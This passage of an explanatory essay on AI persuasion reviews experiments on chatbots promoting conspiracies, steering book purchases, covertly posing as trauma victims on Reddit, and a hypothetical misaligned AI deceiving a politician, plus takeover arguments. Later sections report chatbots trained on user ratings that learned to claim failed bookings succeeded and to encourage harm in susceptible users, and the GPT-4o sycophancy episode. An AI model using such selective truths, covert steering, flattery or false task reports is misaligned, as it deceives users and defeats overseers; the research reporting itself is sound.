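Telling the AI to be accurate cut its success at promoting conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and hardly changed its success at arguing against them. The wording of the instruction may matter, since merely telling models to use facts had made some of them less accurate in the 19-model study.

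The rule worked partly by stopping the AI from promoting a theory in 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out accurate information, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the AI did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. The researchers attribute this to the AI emphasising suggestive facts, leaving out context, and putting true statements side by side so that they implied something false.

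Anyone who wants to mislead people will leave out the accuracy instruction, so it protects people only if the developer builds something like it into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows that this is possible. Given the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, it tried to promote the conspiracy theory in only 21 per cent of conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Among people it was assigned to persuade, belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three models followed their instructions in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. People were easy to mislead when the model complied, so their protection in this experiment came from the model's behaviour.

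### Corrections and public posts

Correction worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told the people the AI had misled that it might have used false information, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. But the conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and the second chatbot had the whole transcript, including the first one's instructions. Outside an experiment, a friend or a journalist rarely knows what a chatbot told someone last week.

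Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

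People may be more careful about what they post because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs an AI creates may spread less than feared. But people also act on beliefs they never post about, for example when they vote or decide whether to take a medicine.

### When people can tell

Conspiracy theories are hard for most people to check, so listeners might do better with questions they can reason about. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with GPT-4.5. The first conversation was about a question the student felt sure of. When the AI disagreed with a student, it persuaded them 84 per cent of the time if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. More than half the students who were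 confident and correct still gave up their answer.

On questions the students were unsure about, the advantage disappeared. When nobody told them the correct answers along the way, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 per cent of them on the fifth question, compared with 90 per cent for an AI that had been right every time.

In a later experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer to it. An AI that had been wrong throughout persuaded 48 per cent of students who had received no feedback, but only 21 per cent of those who had learned the correct answer after each conversation. But people often ask chatbots questions whose answers they will not learn for years, if at all, such as whether a career or a tax policy is a good idea.

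### How true evidence can steer a rational judge

A chatbot that never lied could still choose which truths to present. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a persuader can gain from this kind of control over evidence, even when the listener is perfectly rational.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question, but must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

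Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all, because each is more likely to be innocent than guilty. With an investigation that reveals the whole truth, the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for 3/7 of the innocent ones:

| Outcome | Guilty | Innocent | Probability of guilt | Verdict |
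|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | 0.5 | Convict |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | 0 | Acquit |

The probability in the first row comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, despite knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions. (At exactly 0.5 the judge could go either way, and the model assumes a conviction. Implicating slightly fewer innocent people would settle the matter.)

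The prosecutor can't do better than this. A rational judge's beliefs may rise or fall in individual cases, but on average they must equal the starting belief of 0.3. Here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so at most 60 per cent of cases can end in conviction.

That limit does protect the judge. Of the defendants whom the judge considers 50 per cent likely to be guilty, exactly half are guilty. Following the prosecutor's evidence also leads to no more mistakes than acquitting everyone. Either way, 70 verdicts out of 100 are correct, and with the evidence these are 30 convictions and 40 acquittals. But the investigation doesn't make the judge more accurate, even though a full one would have made every verdict correct. It also changes who is harmed by the errors, because 30 innocent people now go to prison, whereas before 30 guilty people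 went free.

### What real listeners don't know

The protection depends on conditions that a conversation with a chatbot seldom meets. In the model described in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), the listener knows which method the persuader chose for producing evidence before seeing any result. The listener and the persuader also start with the same belief, and the listener applies Bayes' rule without error. Someone using a chatbot sees the answer but usually not the instructions behind it or the facts it left out.

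Suppose the judge wrongly believed that the prosecutor's investigation was a perfect test. The judge would be certain that 60 of the 100 defendants were guilty and 40 were innocent, so the judge's average estimated probability of guilt would be 0.6, twice the true rate. A prosecutor who knew about this mistake could design an investigation that pointed to guilt every time, report each result honestly, and get all 100 defendants convicted.

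The conspiracy experiments suggest that real listeners make a similar mistake. Fact-checks rated 91 per cent of the participants' theories false. Rational listeners who knew how the AI selected its evidence would not, on average, have become more confident in false theories, whichever side the AI took. Yet when the AI had to be accurate, and only about 6 per cent of its claims were false, belief rose by 4.6 points.

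A model can slant a summary without leaving facts out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal rarely changed which facts the models included, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and describe the facts in more flattering terms, such as "just $8,900" where the source gives a maximum of $8,900. A fact-checker would find nothing false or missing in such a summary. *JANUS* does not measure how the summaries affect readers' decisions.

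Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an ordinary part of training, may make the problem worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how four misleading tactics, including unverified claims and true but selective statements, affected people's decisions in a marketplace test. It found that after this training, selective truths did nearly twice as much harm as before and became the most damaging of the four.

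### Choosing a book

Shopping shows how selection works when a company pays for it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20 per cent of the time.

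| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the proportion of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22 per cent of people reported any steering when the chatbot promoted books without labels, and 15 per cent did when it promoted them covertly.

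Switching from a search page to a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. The large effect came from telling the chatbot to persuade, which it did largely by underselling the alternatives. It wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and it was far more likely to attach caveats to the unsponsored books. Those caveats, along with flat descriptions of the unsponsored books, were better predictors of people choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this does not prove that the caveats caused the choices. The models also exaggerated the merits of sponsored books and very occasionally made things up, so their persuasion was not entirely truthful.

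The "Sponsored" labels reduced the effect by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The prosecutor example suggests why they did so little. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor produced the evidence, but shoppers who see a label learn only that someone has paid, not what the chatbot could have said in favour of the other books.

The extent of the harm is less clear. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar instead of their book, about a third kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. Most of those who had kept their book therefore still wanted it, which is roughly what the endorsement test requires. But a novel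 costs a few dollars, and people might feel differently about a loan or an insurance policy a chatbot had steered them towards.

Commercial assistants have so far been more cautious. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and they may appear below its answers. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), the companies' documents mostly describe clearly labelled advertisements. These are closer to the placement that barely affected which books people chose than to the persuasion that did affect it. That difference in effect gives companies a commercial reason to move advertising into the answer itself.

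Users have at least one simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because the chatbot has to describe every product under the same headings, which makes it harder to undersell the rivals. But people have to think to ask for one, and most of the book buyers had no idea the chatbot was steering them.

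## How far AI persuasion could go, and what holds it back

In experiments, AI systems move opinions a few points further than skilled people do, and most of the change fades within months. Super-persuasion would require much more. Whether anyone could build an AI capable of it depends partly on how AI systems learn and how easily people change their minds.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021), written about a year before ChatGPT appeared, examines how far AI persuasion could go with roughly $100 million of work on top of general progress in machine learning. The essay draws heavily on the researcher Carl Shulman's ideas.

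### Why persuasive ability might keep growing

Persuasion suits machine learning because a developer can measure success soon after each attempt. A ten-minute argument with someone produces a result as soon as it ends, while an AI managing a company might need a year to produce one. Barnes estimates that $100 million would pay for 5 million hours of practice with people paid $20 an hour. That is enough for 30 million ten-minute conversations, each followed by a report of what the person now thinks.

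The reward model in the 19-model study was trained on about one five-hundredth as many conversations as Barnes describes, and it added at most 2.3 points. Training at that larger scale might add a lot, or the gains might level off early.

An AI also has unlimited time for each person, unlike a canvasser or a friend. Barnes suspects that friends and partners influence people's views far more than strangers do, though good data are hard to get. If Barnes is right, an AI with only ordinary charm could change many people's opinions by talking to each of them every day, even if no single conversation were remarkable.

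Over months of conversation, the AI would also learn which of a person's beliefs depend on which others. Two people may refuse the same vaccine, one because they distrust the drug company and the other because a cousin fell ill after an injection, and an argument that persuades one would not persuade the other. In most experiments, personal data have made systems only slightly more persuasive, but those systems had just a handful of facts about each person.

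Barnes's most important point is that the AI does not have to win each argument. It only has to persuade people to trust it above other sources and to come back before the effect wears off. This changes what the evidence on fading means. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40 per cent of any shift remains a month later, and the person has one such conversation every month. If the effects simply add up, the person's view eventually settles into a cycle:

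- just after each conversation, it is 16.7 points from where it started;
- a month later, just before the next one, it is 0.4 × 16.7 = 6.7 points from where it started.

A single conversation would have left an effect of 4 points after a month, so repetition helps, but not enormously. But if each conversation made the person more willing to believe the AI, or less inclined to ask anyone else, later conversations would have larger effects than earlier ones. No experiment has yet followed people for long enough to find out whether this happens.

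Barnes suggests treating the most charismatic humans, given plenty of time and information about their target, as a lower limit on what is possible. Cult leaders have persuaded some people to give up their families and savings. Barnes also mentions delusions caused by brain damage or drugs, such as the firm belief that impostors have replaced one's relatives. These show that a brain can hold a conviction against overwhelming evidence, but not that anyone could install a belief of their choosing, which Barnes thinks is much harder. Barnes speculates that beliefs about whom to trust may be easier to tamper with than most, but offers little evidence.

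### Three forecasts from 2021

Barnes defined three kinds of persuasive AI precisely enough that someone could later check whether they existed. Each definition requires the AI to succeed with about half of the people who try it.

| Kind of AI | What it would have to achieve | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | People know that the AI may lie to them and fake its evidence. After talking to it for as long as they like, they trust it above other sources for at least the next few days. | 15% |
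| Companion | After some months, people have an emotional bond with the AI. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and someone else controls which opinions it conveys. | 30% |
| Assistant | People expect the AI to be more reliable than their friends on questions they cannot check. They let it filter their news and find it hard to switch to another product. | 30% |

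The probabilities are for such a system being technically possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods, not for one ever existing. Barnes expected other dangers to matter more once AI could plan this way, and called the numbers "very made-up".

Developers have come closest to building the assistant. Millions of people ask chatbots for advice on questions they cannot check, and the students who received no feedback kept accepting answers from an AI that had been wrong every time. It is less certain that half of all users would rank a chatbot above their friends. Companion products also attract devoted users, but people who seek out a companion are unlikely to be typical, and a bond with a chatbot does not necessarily give it as much influence over their politics as a partner would have.

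The highly competent persuader is still the furthest away. In the election experiments, people changed their minds even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, which is a small step towards such a persuader. But they talked to it only in text, for minutes, about one choice. If people came to prefer that chatbot to every other source of information for days, that would be a far larger change than the 3.9-point shift towards Kamala Harris.

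### Reasons to expect a limit

Barnes's main reason for doubt is evolutionary. For as long as people have lived in groups, those who were easy to manipulate have tended to lose out, so natural selection should have removed the easy ways to manipulate people. A stranger would therefore be unlikely to find words that make people act against their interests after a short conversation.

Past attempts to manipulate people have often had little effect. The CIA's MKUltra programme, which began in the 1950s, tried drugs and other methods of mind control with little success. Barnes adds that the programme does not seem to have been careful, which weakens the example. Forgers have long been able to fake photographs without causing much harm. Political persuasion also has a poor record, since only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their leaning from one major party to the other between 2011 and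 2017. When studies found that propaganda or misinformation measurably affected voting, the effect was typically one or two percentage points, although people had often seen only minutes of such material a week.

These are good reasons to doubt that a short video could take over someone's mind, but weaker reasons to doubt the influence of an assistant that has given someone sound advice for two years, because the evolutionary argument concerns people whom the listener has no reason to trust. Evolved caution also depends on cues such as a shifty manner or a reputation for lying, and a chatbot's mistakes come in the same fluent prose as everything else it writes. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation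 of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

Weak feedback may be a more serious obstacle. A developer can easily ask people what they think at the end of a conversation, but people may say things they don't believe, or believe things for a day and then forget them. A system that trains on these answers will become good at eliciting them. Lasting changes in belief take much longer to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues got new ratings from 2,782 people, but only after five to ten months. A developer who waited that long for each round of feedback would get one or two rounds a year.

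Barnes points out that lasting persuasion becomes easier to measure once people talk to the same AI regularly. The company can then check later conversations to see whether an opinion has lasted, and look at what people buy or read to see whether they act on it. Companies whose products people already use every day are therefore best placed to train an AI for lasting persuasion.

### Finding an argument and checking it

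Another possible limit comes from mathematics. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a persuader who has a list of facts and wants a listener to believe some claim E with a probability of at least p. The persuader can report any selection R from the list. The listener then updates by the ordinary rule of conditional probability:

P(E | R) = P(E and every fact in R) / P(every fact in R)

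The persuader's problem is to find out whether any selection brings this probability up to p.

A persuader can check a selection of facts quickly, with two probabilities and a division, but finding one that works is harder because facts change one another's meaning. A suspect's purchase of a long knife looks incriminating until the jury learns that she is a chef. The persuader therefore can't score each fact separately and report the ones with the highest scores. Trying every selection quickly becomes impractical, since 20 facts allow about a million selections and 40 allow more than a trillion.

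Wojtowicz's theorem states that this problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a solution in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty arises, for example, when each fact answers several objections to the claim but also slightly weakens support for it. The persuader then needs a small set of facts that together answer every objection. Finding such a set is the set cover problem, a standard example of NP-completeness.

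(The published proof starts from a related problem, exact cover, and contains a slip. It treats a group of sets with no element common to all of them as if no two of them overlapped. The theorem survives, because a proof that starts from set cover avoids the mistake.)

The theorem helps explain why facts that anyone could look up still change people's minds, because people can have the facts without noticing which of them, put together, make a strong case. Wojtowicz also uses it to explain why law, lobbying and public relations employ so many people, since someone has to search for those combinations. An AI that searches faster than they can would have a real advantage.

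The theorem doesn't set a limit on AI persuasion, because it concerns the hardest cases and many real ones are easy. For example, a persuader who wants the average of a set of independent measurements to look high can simply report the highest ones. A persuader also rarely needs the best possible argument, only one that works, and an argument that took a long search to find can be sent to a million people. Wojtowicz compares the problem to finding mathematical proofs, which is hard in the same sense, and AI systems now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades.

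Wojtowicz also writes that, in the worst case, the computation needed for the search can grow exponentially with the number of facts. NP-completeness alone does not establish this, because there might be a search method whose computation grows more slowly.

Quick checking also does little to protect the listener. In this model, checking means confirming that the reported facts make the claim more probable. A listener can do that without error and still not know what the persuader left out.

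### From one conversation to an electorate

Even if AI systems become much better at changing the minds of people who talk to them, they still have to get people to talk to them. Simon accepts that AI persuasion is real but calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers get people's attention by paying them, which a political campaign cannot do for a whole electorate.

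Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a campaign gets 2 per cent of voters to talk to its chatbot, the conversation moves them by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the shift lasts until the election. The average opinion of all voters then changes by

0.02 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.08 points

on a scale from 0 to 100. To move the average by a full point, the campaign would have to reach a quarter of the electorate.

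Reaching more people could increase AI's total effect on opinion more than persuading each person better. Someone who starts in the middle of the scale can move by at most 50 points, five times the shift assumed here, while the number of people reached can grow fiftyfold, from 2 per cent to everyone. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* draws the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues also note, in discussing their own results, that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how strongly it affects each of them.

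However, an average can understate a campaign's effect. If all of those conversations were in a tenth of the constituencies, the average there would move by 0.8 points, and a close race can be decided by less. Points on an attitude scale also don't correspond directly to votes. A shift from 48 to 52 might change a person's vote, even though a shift from 10 to 30 probably would not.

The cost of reaching people also limits how much cheaper AI makes persuasion. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Generating a chatbot's text costs almost nothing, so the saving would be far larger if producing the argument were the main expense.

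Hackenburg and colleagues expect other barriers. Messaging services and social networks check who is opening accounts, and they may check more strictly as AI improves. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from a machine, although labelling a message as AI-generated has not so far been shown to make it less persuasive.

### How persuasive present systems are

In an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch tries to combine the experimental results with evidence from outside the experiments. The professional tier, one of the four described earlier, covers salespeople, marketers, writers and diplomats doing their ordinary work. The peak human tier covers people such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation, or the best comedians at comedy. A superhuman persuader would be meaningfully better than these people in several important respects.

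In experiments, AI systems have quickly become more persuasive. Linch cites a 2024 test by the AI company Anthropic that found Claude 3 roughly as persuasive as human writers, and a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that found no significant difference between language models and people. By 2026, AI systems were beating professional canvassers and champion debaters in typed conversation. Linch still rates them below the median professional overall, mainly because AI persuasion seems to have had so little effect on the world.

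How far this should lower the estimate depends on what counts as persuasion. If it means changing the minds of people who are already listening, small effects in the world are weak evidence about an AI's ability, because the effects may be small only because few people were listening. But Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention, building relationships and starting mass movements. By that definition, attracting an audience is part of the skill, and present systems have shown little ability to do it. An AI may therefore be better than a professional in a 14-minute text chat and worse at the rest of the professional's job.

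### The covert experiment on Reddit

One experiment outside the laboratory suggests that controlled studies may underestimate how persuasive AI systems are. Researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to write replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark the replies that changed their minds. The accounts were anonymous, and the other users did not know they were arguing with an AI. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

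According to Linch, the AI's success in changing minds placed it at the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In a more conventional test, OpenAI had asked contractors to rate arguments the same model wrote in the style of the forum, and it had reached about the 78th percentile. If persuasive ability follows a bell curve, the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations.

The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch agrees that the study was unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, because people who want to use AI for manipulation won't seek ethics approval. Experiments that forbid such lies may miss part of what AI systems can do.

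The percentiles make the comparison look more precise than it is. A contractor's rating of an argument is not the same measure as a user's report of having changed their mind, which may explain some of the gap. The forum's human users also include people who reply carelessly. Because the AI mixed invented identities with ordinary arguments, it is unclear from its ranking how much the lies contributed.

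The experiment also doesn't refute Simon's point about attention. People on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them and promised to consider the answers. The AI did very well there, but on most of the internet it would first have to get people's attention.

### The 2026 midterm elections

CBS News's *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes candidates in the American elections of November 2026 who used AI chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One was Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who told the reporter he was "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns give the chatbots approved material. The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

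Few voters wanted to talk to one firm's AI, whose 3 million texts led to about 35,000 conversations, a rate of 1.2 per cent. At that rate, a campaign would have to send about 1.7 texts per voter to start conversations with 2 per cent of the electorate. Even if every conversation had worked as well as a typical experiment, with a 10-point shift of which 40 per cent lasted, the average lasting gain would have been about 0.05 points per text. A brief exchange with a campaign is unlikely to work that well.

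Chatbots that people already use have less trouble getting attention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية* (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper article, reports on a Yale study of about 2,500 people in 35 states with Senate races who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 36 per cent asked for help choosing a candidate. When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok recommended anyone with some regularity, in 14 per cent of conversations. Once users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations and Claude in 40 per cent, with Grok and Gemini in between. The researchers did not assess whether the recommendations were accurate or politically biased.

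In an October survey by the Pew Research Center, only 8 per cent of American adults said they had used chatbots for election information during the 2026 campaign. But that is four times the reach assumed in the earlier calculation, and no campaign had to pay for it. If every chatbot leaned the same way and moved these people as much as in the experiments, the average would shift by 0.32 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but the calculation suggests that the companies behind popular chatbots could influence voters more than a campaign with its own chatbot could.

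Campaigns have started paying attention to what chatbots tell voters. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports liberal candidates, describes software that tracks chatbots' answers about a race. When voters asked about one transit board election near Denver, the chatbots seemed to have no information about the office. The candidate arranged for Ballotpedia, an election information website, to have profiles of him and his opponents so that chatbots would find the race. This was harmless and probably useful to voters. A less scrupulous campaign could plant slanted material on the websites that chatbots rely on, and people would then get its message from a chatbot they had chosen to consult.

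A chatbot can also affect an election without persuading anyone, by giving voters wrong information about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on tests of seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers used an automated connection to the model. The researchers said a separate check through the ordinary website had produced comparable results.

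None of these reports measures how people voted. The closest evidence comes from an earlier election, California's November 2024 referendums. Before the vote, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly assigned voters to use either a traditional digital voter guide or BallotBot, a chatbot with access to official guide information. BallotBot helped people answer detailed questions about the measures and made them less overconfident, but it had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. Its designers built it to inform people, so the experiment provides little evidence about chatbots that take a side.

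Published experiments on people also lag behind the technology. The newest models in the 2026 contest with human experts included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and companies have released stronger models since.

### People who are already listening

Limited attention makes it hard to influence millions of people, but it is much less of an obstacle when the target is an official who consults an AI all day. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that wants a politician to believe, falsely, that a longtime adviser is working against them. In this scenario, the politician has reason to trust the AI, because the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs after they ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill.

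Over the following month, the AI raises its concerns in its usual helpful tone. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot. A think tank criticizes the adviser's record in a report written with AI help, and the politician receives constituent emails, some of them fake, demanding action on an issue the adviser had said to ignore. When the politician asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it provides the weakest available. The lie succeeds without any single message having to be brilliant, because it looks like hundreds of true and useful warnings and because the sources that seem to confirm it depend on the same AI.

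The essay limits its conclusion to somewhat surprising beliefs, and doubts that any AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. It also assumes that the AI is trying to deceive, that different AI systems may cooperate in the deception, and that nobody has taken precautions. Politicians have always depended on generals and economists whose work they cannot check, and some of those experts have had agendas. Politicians are usually protected because experts disagree and a second opinion is available. The scenario is frightening mainly because it removes that second opinion. A government that kept some of its sources independent of the AI would be much harder to fool, though the essay warns that officials who pause to check may fall behind those who trust the AI.

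In 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a series of talks called the Hinton Lectures on how AI systems might take control from humans. He lists politics and persuasion among the advantages AI systems could have, along with hacking, drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks a takeover would be about as likely as not if developers built advanced AI as fast and as easily as they could, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. An AI with several of these advantages would not need to be a super-persuader, because it might only need to talk a few people out of intervening while it acted by other means.

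In 2021, Barnes judged the danger from persuasion itself to be perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems that seek power, and expected manipulation to be just one tool for an AI that could plan strategically. Christiano expects AI abilities to grow much faster within a year or two, which would leave little time when persuasive AI was the main concern. He also argues that current training already produces models that cheat, lie and sometimes manipulate people to get high scores. Such a model would most need to persuade the people who test and supervise it, and their job includes reading what it writes.

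## How optimising for approval and attention produces flattery and addictive content

Approval from ordinary users, as well as from professional testers, shapes AI systems. Companies record what users click on, how they rate answers and how long they stay, and can train a product to raise any of these numbers. Such a product can change what people want and believe even if nobody meant to persuade them.

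### How the loop works

To get people to watch for longer, the developer of a video app records which videos each person finishes, skips or shares. The developer uses these records to train a model to predict how long that person would watch each available video, and the app shows the ones with the highest predictions. The developer then retrains the model on the person's reactions to those videos, and the cycle repeats.

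Viewing time may rise because the app gets better at finding what a person already likes, or because the person changes. Someone who used to watch ten minutes of woodworking after dinner might start opening the app whenever they feel bored, or become absorbed in a political quarrel they had never heard of until the app showed them forty clips about it. The app records the extra minutes but not whether it satisfied a taste or created one, so training reinforces doing either.

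As with the video service that steers people into very long series, nobody has to intend this. If angry people keep scrolling, the app will show more of what makes people angry. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that sensational posts and posts hostile to the other political side attract more engagement.

The same loop can shape a chatbot, with thumbs-up ratings in place of viewing time. A chatbot can change in more ways than a feed can, because it writes every answer itself, while the video app only chooses among existing videos.

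### Training on a thumbs-up

User ratings appeal to companies because they are free and arrive constantly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot might learn from them. The researchers took a small Llama model that already had safety training and had it talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They then trained the model towards the conversations users liked and away from the ones they disliked, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

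Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user's knowledge. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded encouragement.

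Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for that, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with as few as 2 per cent of users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else sensible advice.

Some invented numbers show why training would produce this. Suppose that 98 of every 100 users are ordinary and two are susceptible, and that they approve of the chatbot's answers at these rates:

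| What the chatbot gives | Ordinary users | Susceptible users | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice to everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement to everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Harmful encouragement to susceptible users only | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting the two susceptible users raises overall approval by 1.4 points, so training favours it. A company that watched only the average would think its product had improved slightly. Standard tests might not reveal the problem either. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

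Attempts to prevent the behaviour only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75 per cent of it. It did improve the models' scores on the safety tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

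When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It often allowed for deceiving people for their supposed benefit, and only rarely included a harmful motive. This is weak evidence about intent, because the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the results cannot show how many real people would. They do show that a model can learn during training to identify and exploit such users, even if they are a very small group.

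### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of this happened to real users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

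OpenAI explained the cause a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

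The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. They seemed to like the update. But a chatbot trained partly to win approval should do well on a test of whether people approve, so this result could not show whether the approval was deserved. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to weigh against the positive user reactions, and it released the update.

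This is a company's account of its own mistake, which the company calls an early assessment. It published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. The account is still credible because it reflects badly on the company, and because Williams and colleagues had demonstrated the same mechanism six months earlier. The withdrawal was quick because the flattery was crude and reached everyone, so people noticed it. Flattery aimed at 2 per cent of users might have lasted much longer.

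### What flattery does to people's judgement

Sycophancy leaves people more certain of the view they already held, rather than moving them towards a view the chatbot holds, so experiments that measure movement towards the AI's side would miss it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measuring how often chatbots side with users and how this affects them.

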